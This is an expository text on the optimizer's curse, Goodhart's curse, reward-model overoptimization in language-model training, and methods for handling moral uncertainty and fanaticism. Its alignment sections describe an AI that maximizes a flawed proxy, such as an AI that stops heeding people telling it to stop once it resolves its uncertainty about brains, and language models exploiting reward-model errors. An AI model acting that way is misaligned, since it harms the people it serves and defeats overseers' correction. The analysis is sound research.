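Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose an executive must choose one of three investments, all worth zero. Her analysts estimate the value of each, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, but the executive picks the highest of the three. That estimate averages 0.85, so she can expect to be disappointed by that amount. *The Optimizer's Curse and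 How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) gives a figure of about 2 for 30 options.

The curse is weaker when one option really is better than the rest. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced, with the same errors as before:

| Gap between neighboring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
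|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

An option that is far ahead is usually chosen because it is better, so luck affects the result less. The original paper understated the curse because an error in the simulation gave a disappointment of only 0.22 at a gap of 1.

### Disappointment and bad choices

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is over-optimism about the chosen option and does not mean that the choice was bad. At a gap of 1, the executive picks the wrong investment 27% of the time, which loses her about 0.3 on average. But she cannot do better without more information, because all three estimates are equally reliable and the highest one is still the most likely to belong to the best investment. She should therefore still choose that investment, but expect less from it than its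 estimate.

This is no longer true when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard error of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, with a standard error of $100. The highest estimate among the good options will usually be about $12. Each bad option has a 37% chance of getting an estimate above that, so at least one of the five will do so about 90% of the time.

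The highest estimate averages about $99, but the option it belongs to is worth about −$17 on average. Choosing at random would have been better, at −$5. Adding options makes the outcome worse, because with 50 of each kind a bad one would almost always have the highest estimate. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* reports the same pattern in a simulation where some regions of the search space are noisier than others. As the search examined more points, the true value of its choice fell, eventually below that of random sampling.

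### Errors in the values themselves

An agent that is unsure about values can make several kinds of mistakes in addition to the ordinary ones about facts. It may have the wrong credences, or the wrong exchange rate between two theories. It may also misjudge what a hypothesis implies in unfamiliar cases. Someone who worked out a view of fairness by thinking about families and villages may have little idea what it implies for a population of 10^100.

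These errors multiply, because a hypothesis contributes its credence times its stakes to the expected value. If the agent assigns twice the credence it should and three times the correct stakes, the contribution is six times too large. When many independent factors multiply, their product roughly follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal one.

Suppose ten hypotheses are equally likely and have the same true scale. The agent estimates each scale with a log-normal error whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of the estimates will be within a factor of 2.7 of the truth, and half will be too high. But the highest estimate will typically be about 4.5 times too high.

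If each hypothesis favors its own kind of project, the agent should be indifferent among the ten kinds, but it will put everything into one and believe that one is unusually valuable. The error can also make the agent reject a good compromise. Suppose a compromise project is worth 0.25 points per unit under every hypothesis, while a specialized project is worth one point under its own hypothesis and nothing under the others. The compromise has a true expected value of 0.25, compared with 0.10 for each specialized project. The agent will reject the compromise whenever one hypothesis accounts for more than a quarter of the total estimated scale, and in this example the most overrated hypothesis usually does.

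The curse can also produce fanatical domination when no theory has unusually high stakes. Suppose an agent gives 80% credence to a group of mainstream theories that favor one action by a point. It gives 1% to each of 20 obscure theories, each of which favors a different action by a point and ranks all other actions equally. No obscure theory should outweigh the mainstream ones. But suppose the agent has little idea how to compare the two groups, so that the logarithm of its error about each obscure theory's scale has a standard deviation of 3. An obscure theory will outweigh the mainstream ones if its stakes look more than 80 times as large as they are. The chance of this is about 7% for each obscure theory, and 78% for at least one of the 20.

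Underestimates do not offset this. Underestimating an obscure theory's stakes a hundredfold changes little, because the theory had hardly any influence to begin with, but overestimating them a hundredfold makes that theory determine the decision.

How much this matters depends on how the agent compares its hypotheses. Clara, who doubts only whether beauty matters as well as pleasure, can measure both hypotheses in units of pleasure, so her error in scale should be small. The Total View's lead in the extinction case also depends on a shared unit, and most of the error there is in forecasts of the future population. The curse is most dangerous when theories have no common content, because the exchange rate between them is then close to a guess.

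### Shrinking estimates toward a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about an option's value and to combine it with what the agent believed beforehand. Suppose the agent's prior belief about an option's value follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and its estimate V has an error with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, its best guess after seeing the estimate is:

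m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (V − m)

The fraction in brackets is close to one for a reliable estimate and close to zero for a very noisy one. If every option has the same prior and the same error, the formula pulls all the estimates toward m by the same proportion, so their order stays the same, but the order can change if the errors differ.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, and that number is exact. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of those labels is 60. Suppose someone expected boxes to hold about 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5. After seeing the label of 60, their best guess for that box should be about 49, so the box with exactly 50 is the better choice.

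The same method solves Arbital's problem. Suppose the prior has a mean of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15, the actual figures for the ten options. An estimate of $12 with an error of $2 shrinks only to $11.70, while an estimate of $100 with an error of $100 shrinks to about −$2.70. An option with an error of $100 would need an estimate above $750 to be chosen.

An agent with the right prior does not suffer from the curse. Let μi be the true value of option i, and let v̂i be the agent's expectation of μi given all the raw estimates. The agent chooses the option with the highest v̂. The raw estimates determine which option that is, so the expected value of the chosen option, given those estimates, is its v̂. This holds for any set of estimates, so on average the agent gets what it expected.

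The raw estimates lack this property even though they are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average for a given true value. The agent knows the estimate, not the true value, so it needs a number that is right on average for a given estimate.

Shrinkage can also limit the influence of the obscure theories. Suppose the agent believes beforehand that their real scales vary log-normally, with a standard deviation of 1 in the logarithm, while its errors still have a standard deviation of 3. It should then treat a theory whose stakes look 80 times as large as the mainstream ones as having stakes about 2.4 times as large. The theory would take over the decision only if its stakes looked about 10^17 times as large.

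Shrinkage greatly weakens a very high estimate only if the agent's prior makes enormous stakes extremely rare. If the agent thinks some theories do have enormous stakes, and its credence falls off slowly as the stakes grow, the estimate will keep much of its force. Shrinkage corrects mistakes about stakes, so it gives the agent no reason to discount the Total View if the population figures are right.

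### When the prior is wrong

Another commenter objected that the adjusted figures are themselves estimates and so might be subject to the same curse. They are, to the extent that the prior or the assumed errors are wrong. Suppose the agent in Arbital's example knows that its estimates of four of the bad options are very noisy, but wrongly thinks that its estimate of the fifth is accurate to within $2. It will discount the four estimates and barely adjust the fifth. This mistake leads it to choose a bad option 37% of the time. A search through more options will find more such mistakes.

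*AISC team report*, from the research program AI Safety Camp, gives two reasons to expect mistakes. Good priors are notoriously hard to specify, and exact calculation may require too much computation. The actions that look best also tend to be unlike those the designers have data about, so the agent relies most on its prior where nobody has checked it.

An agent can admit that its estimate may be wrong and still act as if it were right. *All I know is Goodhart*, another essay by Armstrong, considers an agent that knows its objective is only a proxy for the true one. The agent thinks each error is exactly as likely as the same error with the opposite sign, so the possible errors cancel out in the average and the mean objective is the proxy itself. The agent will therefore maximize the proxy unless it knows something about the direction of the error, for example that very high scores are usually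 too high.

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* proposes calibration as a test. An agent is calibrated if nobody could improve its estimates by systematically raising or lowering those in a certain range. Updating by Bayes' rule does not guarantee this unless one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Demski thinks that learning methods designed for calibration would do better, since an agent that has often seen estimates of a certain kind turn out too high will stop trusting them. But this works only for kinds of estimate the agent has seen many times, and the most extreme options are inherently rare.

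If the true value hypothesis is missing from the agent's list, the agent gives it zero credence, and no evidence can raise that. The agent can still become almost certain of a false hypothesis. Suppose it starts with even odds on two false hypotheses, and each observation is 1.1 times as likely under one as under the other. After 100 observations, the odds are nearly 14,000 to one, because the agent's credences only measure how well each hypothesis predicts the evidence compared with the others on the list. Demski adds that when the evidence is inconsistent, the agent's beliefs may never settle.

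Armstrong replies by defining human values as the output of a procedure that builds them from observations of people. The right answer is then on the list by definition, if the list includes everything the procedure could produce. This moves the difficulty to choosing the procedure. Demski also doubts that people have exact utility functions, and would prefer methods that do not require the truth to be on the list.

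An agent can also include the true hypothesis but give it very low starting credence. Many learning methods favor simple hypotheses, and a standard rule halves a hypothesis's starting credence for every extra bit needed to write it down. If the true account of human values takes 20 bits more than a crude one, it starts with about a millionth of the crude one's credence. Twenty observations, each twice as likely under the true account as under the crude one, would make their credences about equal.

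But ordinary life may not supply those observations. People usually smile when they are happy, so the hypothesis that smiles are valuable and the hypothesis that happiness is valuable predict similar behavior. Until the evidence distinguishes them, the odds stay near a million to one, and the agent will pursue smiles unless the stakes are about a million times as large under the happiness hypothesis.

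### Goodhart's curse

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Arbital gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code and so made the number of lines a worse guide to their productivity. Yudkowsky combined this law with the optimizer's curse and called the result Goodhart's curse. The argument concerns an AI that learns human values, and it separates three quantities:

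- **V**, the true values of the humans.
- **T**, the formal target that the designers give the AI, in the hope that it means V.
- **U**, the AI's current estimate of T.

Because the AI searches for options with high U, it tends to find options where U is higher than V. A more powerful AI searches more options and finds larger gaps. Learning closes the gap between U and T, because the AI gathers evidence about its target, but it doesn't reduce the gap between T and V, which comes from a mistake by the designers.

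Moral uncertainty protects against disasters only if the AI is in doubt wherever its values are wrong. An AI that is unsure about T and averse to risk will avoid actions that it thinks might turn out very badly, but it can still choose a disaster that it has no doubts about. Suppose that out of a million options, 10,000 are disasters that score higher on U than any safe option, and the AI's doubts lead it to reject all but ten of them. A random choice from the remaining options would have about one chance in 100,000 of being a disaster, but an AI that picks the option with the highest score is certain to pick one.

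In Arbital's example, an AI's target is whatever human brains want, in some precisely defined sense. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats human behavior as evidence, and a warning not to kill the cat changes its plans. Later it resolves its doubts by scanning a brain in full detail and finds that, by the designers' definition, brains want heroin most. The AI now has nothing to learn from people shouting at it to stop. The target was wrong from the start, but early on the AI's uncertainty kept it from acting on the mistake. This is the problem of fully updated deference again, with a reason why the final objective is likely to be bad.

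Designers could try to make the AI so cautious that it never underestimates the danger. Arbital argues that such an AI might never act, and that its programmers would then be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that seemed safe. The AI's search would find any mistakes in their definition of "safe".

Arbital says that nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse, and gives two reasons for caution. The first comes from the researcher Scott Garrabrant. If a measure and the true value are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5, an option four standard deviations above average on the measure will be about two above average in true value. The measure overstates how good the option is, but choosing the option with the highest score is still the best policy.

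The other reason is that the relation between a proxy and the true goal need not be symmetrical. Filling the world with microscopic smiling faces would create no happiness, but making people happy would create more smiles than usual. This may be a clue to the missing conditions, but Arbital does not work it out. As it stands, the argument shows that an AI's uncertainty protects it only as well as that uncertainty tracks its real mistakes, but not how bad the chosen option will be when the uncertainty misses one.

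### When error swamps true value

Later research has answered part of this question, and much depends on how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. It examines how the average V among options with U above a threshold changes as the threshold rises.

Suppose V is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and X is independent of V. The table compares an X that has the same distribution as V with a heavy-tailed X that exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x of at least 1.

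| Threshold for U | Average V, normal error | Average V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With normal errors, a very high total most likely comes from V and X both being high, so stricter selection keeps raising the expected V of the chosen option. With heavy-tailed errors, it most likely comes from a single enormous error, and V stays at about its average. Kwa and colleagues prove versions of both results for broad classes of distributions. They call the second outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although in their model the chosen option is no better or worse than an average one.

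El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of true value. In one case, large errors tend to occur where the true value is low, and optimizing the measure drives the true value toward zero. A lighter tail then makes the true value fall faster, so the outcome does not depend on the tail alone.

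Averaging several value hypotheses helps much less when errors have heavy tails. With independent normal errors, one hypothesis is off by four standard deviations about once in 32,000 options, but the average of ten hypotheses is off by that much less than once in 10^36. With the heavy-tailed error in the table, averaging ten hypotheses makes a very large error only about ten times rarer, because one hypothesis with a huge error is enough to pull up the average. In both cases, averaging does not reduce errors that all ten hypotheses share.

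### Evidence from reward models

The best evidence on these questions comes from training language models with reward models. Each reward model is a single estimated value function. Developers usually limit the search for high scores by penalizing the language model for drifting from the original model. They normally base the penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(P/Q) over the trained model's responses, where P is the probability of a response under the trained model and Q is its probability under the original.

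Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when rewards have heavy tails. Suppose the original model's rewards exceed x with probability 1/x². Rewards above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million responses and average 20,000. If training raises their frequency to one in 1,000, the average reward rises by about 20 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.01. Training toward even rarer and higher rewards can raise the average by any amount with arbitrarily little divergence. If the high rewards are errors, the model's responses are no better than before.

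They then tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 responses from a language model, and most of the results looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also ran an automated search for inputs with abnormally high rewards. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while requiring more than 13 units of divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it could have missed some with higher rewards.

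A reward model can be unsafe to optimize even if its errors have light tails. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized against the small models, the score the large model gave the results rose at first and then fell. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in such cases depend on the true value.

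In their example, V follows a standard normal distribution. The error X is zero when V is outside the range from −1 to 1, and random with a mean of zero when V is inside it. The proxy is therefore right on average for any given V, and neither V nor X has heavy tails. But very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre options with large positive errors, so the average V of the selected options never gets much above 1, no matter how strict the selection is.

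Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, deliberately created heavy-tailed rewards. They trained a small language model on the scores of one reward model and evaluated it with a stronger one. In some runs they raised each training score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign, which changes how much better one response scores than another but not their order. With the usual KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising, while the score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. So two value functions can rank every option the same way and still differ in how safe they are to maximize.

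A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes making any one response vastly more probable more heavily, mostly prevented the collapse. The stronger model's score rose and then leveled off. In a second experiment, the heavy tails came from the reward model's own flaws. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to find strings of tokens, often nonsense, that the reward model scored very highly, and they found the same difference between the two penalties. Both experiments used another reward model in place of human judgment, so they show growing disagreement between two models and are only indirect evidence of a loss of quality.

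Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines when developers train a language model directly on people's comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions in complex environments, an AI that pursues a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe once it is capable enough, even though simple or random behavior would have been safe. Limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

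How far it is worth optimizing depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as a choice among responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. This is close to the executive's problem, except that the chooser sees only the results of M comparisons between pairs. If the KL divergence can be at most K, and a fraction p of all responses are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in true reward is at most:

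σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The best of N responses is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average, and always choosing it produces a divergence of roughly log N. This sets the part of the limit that depends on K. The part that depends on M arises because the comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and provide no information about any others. Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimization can only exploit errors.

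Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction about M with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and much smaller ones as proxies. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, though the square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. If the formula is right, doubling the limit that the data place on the gain requires raising M to about the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

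## Rescaling or bounding the value hypotheses

Fanatical domination and mistakes about a theory's stakes both depend on the size of the numbers that a hypothesis assigns. Several remedies limit those numbers, or their influence, before the agent compares its options.

### Range and variance normalization

Normalization divides each hypothesis's scores by some measure of how widely they are spread over a set of options. Range normalization, which the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed, gives the worst option a score of 0 and the best a score of 1:

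V′(a) = (V(a) − min V) / (max V − min V)

Variance normalization subtracts the hypothesis's average score and divides by its standard deviation, so that every hypothesis has a variance of 1:

V′(a) = (V(a) − mean V) / SD(V)

A hypothesis that gives every option the same score has no spread, so both methods leave it unchanged. The agent then applies the expected-value rule to the new scores.

Suppose the steward has only the three specialized kinds of project, and someone multiplies all of H3's values by 1,000. The three all-or-nothing plans now have expected values of 40, 35 and 25,000, so everything goes to kind 3. Range normalization changes these values to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and variance normalization changes them to 0.14, 0.04 and −0.18. Both rank the plans in the same order. Either method stops H3 from dominating, however much its values were inflated, but the best plan still gives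 all 100 units to one kind of project, now kind 1. This is because dividing a linear function by a constant leaves it linear, so its maximum is still at a corner.

Lockhart defended his method by comparing theories to voters, whose votes count equally however strongly they feel. Andrew Sepielli objected that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, and that there is no special reason to equalize their ranges rather than something else. MacAskill and colleagues reply that giving theories equal say makes sense when there is no fact about how two theories compare, because any other scale would arbitrarily favor one of them.

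They give utilitarianism and prioritarianism as an example. Suppose a drug would give Annie nine more years of life. The utilitarian values a life at its length in years, and the prioritarian values it at the square root of its length. If Annie would otherwise die at 16, the drug is worth 9 points to the utilitarian and 1 to the prioritarian. If she would otherwise die at 64, it is worth 9 and about 0.54. Scaling the theories to agree on the first case makes one prioritarian point equal to 9 utilitarian points, while scaling them to agree on the second makes it equal to about 17.

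MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, argue that normalizing by variance gives theories equal influence better than rival methods do. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes one rival, which equalizes the gap between each theory's best option and its average option. Suppose one theory scores nine options at 10 and one at 0, while another scores nine at 0 and one at 10. The gap is 1 for the first theory and 9 for the second, so this method multiplies the first theory's values by nine relative to the second's. Both theories have a standard deviation of 3, so variance normalization scales them equally.

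MacAskill and colleagues also offer two general arguments for variance normalization. The first is that a theory that scores all options equally never affects a decision, so we can measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from uniform. If we plot the scores as a point in space, with one axis per option, the distance to the nearest uniform theory is proportional to the standard deviation. The second argument uses the idea of voting power. If we know nothing about how the agent's credence is divided, variance normalization is the only method under which a tiny increase in credence in any theory improves the expected decision by the same amount on that theory's own scale.

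These arguments have not settled the matter. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong reports that his work on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill in a sense failed, because they found no clear winner.

### Which options to normalize over

The agent can measure each hypothesis's spread over the available options or over all possible options, and this choice can change which action it takes. Suppose H1 has 60% credence, H2 has 40%, and they disagree about which of two available actions is better. The difference in value between the actions is 1% of H1's range over all possible options, but 50% of H2's. If the agent normalizes over all possible options, it takes the action that is better under H2, because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 is greater than 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. If it normalizes over only the two available actions, the difference is 1 under both hypotheses, so it takes the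 action that is better under H1, because 0.6 is greater than 0.4.

When there are only two options, normalization always selects the one favored by the theories with more total credence. This gives the sensible answer in Baker's table with the moderate and fanatical theories. But the agent with one-third credence in Kantian ethics now tells the lie, so the rule no longer gives the result its defenders wanted.

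Under range normalization, adding a third option can make the size of the stakes affect the choice again, but erratically. Suppose H1 (60%) scores A at 10 and B at 9, while H2 (40%) scores A at 0 and B at 10. Range normalization selects A. Now add an option C that scores 0 under both. H1's range is now 10 points instead of 1, so B's normalized score under H1 rises from 0 to 0.9. B now has a higher expected score than A, 0.94 to 0.60, although the agent would never choose C. Armstrong notes that this dependence on irrelevant options affects every normalization that respects unanimity without letting one hypothesis determine every choice.

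Variance also depends on how the agent counts options. MacAskill and colleagues give this example:

| Option | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

Both theories have a variance of 54. If the agent counts two equally good ways of doing D as separate options, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2. An agent with 39% credence in T1 would choose D before the split and A after it. The proposed fix gives each option a size, so that the two versions of D share the size that D had. This works, but the agent needs a principled way to assign sizes.

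A more serious problem arises over several decisions. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalization, like other methods that avoid comparing theories, can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory. Suppose an agent has a third of her credence in each of three theories and can accept or reject three offers:

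| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offer | +1 | +1 | −10 |
| Second offer | −10 | +1 | +1 |
| Third offer | +1 | −10 | +1 |
| All three | −8 | −8 | −8 |

If she normalizes within each decision, she accepts every offer, because theories with two-thirds of her credence favor each one. She ends up 8 points worse off under all three theories. An agent with fixed exchange rates between the theories would have rejected at least one offer, whatever the rates were.

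Normalizing over all possible options fixes the exchange rates, which avoids this result. But nobody can list all possible options, and the Total View has no best or worst option, so its range is undefined. Its variance can still be finite if very large values are rare enough.

Range normalization over all possible options can even produce fanatical domination. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Sophie could lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. She has 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism whose best outcome is saving 10 billion lives and whose worst is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. Her other 1% is in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and classes every action as either permissible or forbidden. The difference in value between lying and telling the truth spans the absolutist theory's whole range but only a minute part of the utilitarian one.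 Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and would have to even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

Variance normalization does better, but it may not do well enough. Suppose the absolutist theory forbids half of all possible options, so its range is two standard deviations, and the lie would save four people. Sophie should then lie only if the standard deviation of utilitarian value over all possible options is below 198 lives. For it to be that low, outcomes involving billions of lives would have to be extraordinarily rare.

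MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to normalize over the available options, partly because an agent can do this in practice. This protects more reliably against domination, but only because it discards most of the information about stakes.

### Baker's objection and three replies

Baker thinks this loss is unacceptable. He imagines an agent who has equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a jokey religion whose main teaching is to take it easy. Intuitively, she should put much more time and money into helping others than into bowling and drinking White Russians, but normalization gives the two views equal influence.

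MacAskill and colleagues can answer that they normalize only theories that cannot be compared. If we can tell that Singer's view has higher stakes than Dudeism, we have a comparison and should use it. This deals with Baker's example, but it also means that normalization doesn't prevent one theory from dominating another when they share a scale. In the extinction case, the Total View would still dominate the person-affecting view.

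A different reply keeps some sensitivity to stakes for every theory. Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, proposes that each theory divide the same total number of points, s, among the options:

V′(a) = s × V(a) / (sum of V over all options)

Leicht compares a world of a trillion people at welfare 100 each with a world of 100 people at welfare 101 each. If each theory has s = 100 points to divide between the two worlds, the Total View gives almost all its points to the larger world, while the Average View splits its points almost equally, 49.75 to 50.25. The agent therefore chooses the larger world if her credence in the Total View is above about 0.5%. A theory has little influence when it assigns the options nearly equal value, and even an absolutist theory can at most put all its points on one option.

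This method is weak because its results depend on where each theory's zero is. If we measure welfare from 100 instead of from 0, the Average View scores the worlds at 0 and 1, and all its points go to the smaller world. The two views then have the same influence, although their rankings and the gaps between their scores haven't changed. Many theories have no natural zero, so someone has to choose one, and that choice determines the stakes the method was supposed to measure.

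Leicht concedes that the method limits the influence of theories with very high stakes. He suggests that an agent could instead raise its credence in consequentialism when a decision affects the far future. This seems wrong, because the size of a decision's effects is not evidence that a theory is true.

MacAskill and colleagues have a third reply, that an agent should also be uncertain about the exchange rate between theories. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie, but has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying. If this theory and utilitarianism agree about the value of a life, lying is infinitely bad under absolutism, and Doug must not lie. If they instead agree about how bad a lie is, saving lives has infinitely high stakes under utilitarianism. On the book's figures, Doug should lie if his credence in utilitarianism on this second scale is at least a ninety-ninth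 of his credence in absolutism, or about 0.01%. The verdict is sensible, but Doug reaches it only because one improbable hypothesis with enormous stakes outweighs another.

### Bounded utility

An agent could limit how much any score can count instead of rescaling theories. One way is to require every theory's values to have an upper limit. But the Total View's values have no upper limit, and if the agent has any credence in such a theory, that theory can dominate its decisions.

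The alternative is for the agent to accept each theory's scores and then convert them into utilities that cannot go beyond a certain limit. Baker considers this function:

U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that is almost straight near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. A score of 5 stays at about 5 and a score of 10 becomes 9.97, but 100 becomes 76 and a million becomes 100. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

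In another of Baker's cases, an agent has 49% credence in one theory and 51% in a second. One action scores 100,000 under the first theory and 0 under the second. The other action scores 0 under the first theory and 10,000 under the second. The table compares the two rules in this case and his earlier ones.

| Case | Expected value | Expected utility, limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth or lie | 4 or −32 | 4.0 or −24.1 |
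| Action favored by the moderate or the fanatical theory | 10 or 15 | 9.97 or 5.0 |
| 100,000 at 49% or 10,000 at 51% | 49,000 or 5,100 | 49 or 51 |

The function passes the first two tests. The agent still tells the truth because of a theory that she thinks is probably false, and she no longer follows the fanatical one. The fanatical theory would need a credence of about 5% to determine her choice, however high its stakes. But in the last case, both scores are so close to the limit that the tenfold difference in stakes disappears, and she picks the wrong action.

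A limit of 100,000 would give the intuitive answer in all three cases, but the same problem would return for scores of 100 million and 10 million. Baker expects this kind of problem for any bounded function. The higher limit also gives less protection against fanatical theories. Such a theory would need a credence of only about 0.005% to determine the choice in the second case, roughly a thousandth of what it needed when the limit was a thousand times lower.

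The result also depends on where we set zero on each theory's scale. If we add 1,000 to both of the moderate theory's scores, they still differ by 5 points, but both utilities are now almost exactly 100. The difference between those utilities is then so small that the fanatical theory determines the choice again. Under the ordinary expected-value rule, adding a constant to a theory's scores never changes a choice.

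Unlike normalization, bounding can also prevent a winner-take-all allocation, because utility has diminishing returns as it approaches the limit. With Baker's function and the three specialized kinds of project, the steward's best plan is to put about 57 units into kind 1, 43 into kind 2 and none into kind 3. If H3's values are a thousand times larger, the steward spends less than half a unit on kind 3, which brings H3's utility close to its limit, and divides the rest much as before. This attractive result depends on the limit being close to the amounts at stake. With a limit of 100,000 and the original values, utility is almost linear over the steward's range, and the steward puts all 100 units into kind 1.

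Bounding also has the drawbacks that Wilkinson describes for any view that rejects fanaticism. The agent may be unsure whether to bound utility at all, and if she weighs decision rules by their stakes, this uncertainty can make her fanatical again.

Uncertainty about the height of the limit has the same effect. Suppose the agent has 99% credence in a limit of 100 and 1% in a limit of a billion, and the fanatical theory's favored action scores a billion on that theory. If she averages the two utility functions, the higher limit adds about 76 points to that action, which was only 5 points behind.

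MacAskill and colleagues are inclined to say that people should follow the correct norms of rationality whatever they believe about those norms. A defender of the limit could say the same. But anyone who says this must explain why people should not also follow the correct moral theory whatever they believe about morality. If they should, they have no need to hedge between moral theories.

### Trimmed means and medians

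Statisticians often deal with outliers by replacing the mean with a statistic that is less sensitive to them. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to moral theories, while still assuming that the theories share a scale. It also defines fanaticism formally. A decision rule is k-fanatical if, for any starting set of theories and any set of actions, one can add theories with a total credence of at most k that dominate the rest. The added theories dominate if the final ranking of the actions is the one they would produce alone and differs from the one the original theories would produce.

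Szabo and colleagues prove that the expected-value rule is k-fanatical for every k above zero. So is maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose lowest score under any theory is highest. They propose two replacements:

- **Trimmed mean:** for each action, discard the theories that give it the lowest scores, up to a total credence of k, do the same for the highest scores, and average the rest.
- **Highest median:** score each action by its weighted median, so that theories scoring it lower have at most half the credence, and so do theories scoring it higher.

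The trimmed mean is fanatical for theories if and only if their total credence exceeds k. The highest median is not fanatical for any credence below one half.

In one example, a firefighting robot has time to attend to only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the room on the right, and there is an even chance that four people are in the room on the left. Under a utilitarian theory with 99% credence, going left scores −1 and going right scores −2. Under a duty-based theory with 1% credence, the scores are −10,000 and −1,000, because going left means abandoning someone who is clearly in danger. If the robot maximizes expected value, it goes right, which scores −11.98 on average against −100.99 for left. It goes left if it instead uses the median score, or if it trims 10% of the credence from each end of the range of scores before averaging.

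The following case shows what each rule ignores.

| Action | X (51%) | Y (40%) | Z (9%) | Mean | Trimmed mean (10%) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −100 | 0 | −38.5 | −38.5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | −1,000 | −88.2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean selects C, the only action that no theory rates as bad. The trimmed mean selects B because it discards the disastrous value that Z assigns to B. The median selects A, also ignoring the low value that Y assigns to A, even though Y has 40% credence.

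Whenever a theory has more than half the credence, the median score for every action is that theory's score. The agent then acts as if certain of that theory, however much is at stake under the others. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest moderate trimming as a compromise. But trimming has an abrupt cutoff. At a setting of 10%, it removes the most extreme scores of a theory with 10% credence but leaves all the scores of a theory with 11%, which can then dominate.

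The two rules also lead to very different allocations for the steward. Trimming 10% changes nothing, because every hypothesis has more credence than that. The steward still puts all 100 units into kind 1, or into kind 3 if H3's values are a thousand times larger. Under the median rule, the best plans put 50 units into each of two kinds, but it makes no difference which two. Funding kinds 2 and 3 is as good as funding kinds 1 and 2, even though H1 is the most probable hypothesis.

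### Replacing a theory's values with the agent's desires

The proposal from Makins to replace a theory's values with the agent's own desires also bears on domination. Let d(a | T) be how strongly the agent desires option a on the supposition that theory T is true. The agent then maximizes:

ED(a) = c1 × d(a | T1) + c2 × d(a | T2) + … + cn × d(a | Tn)

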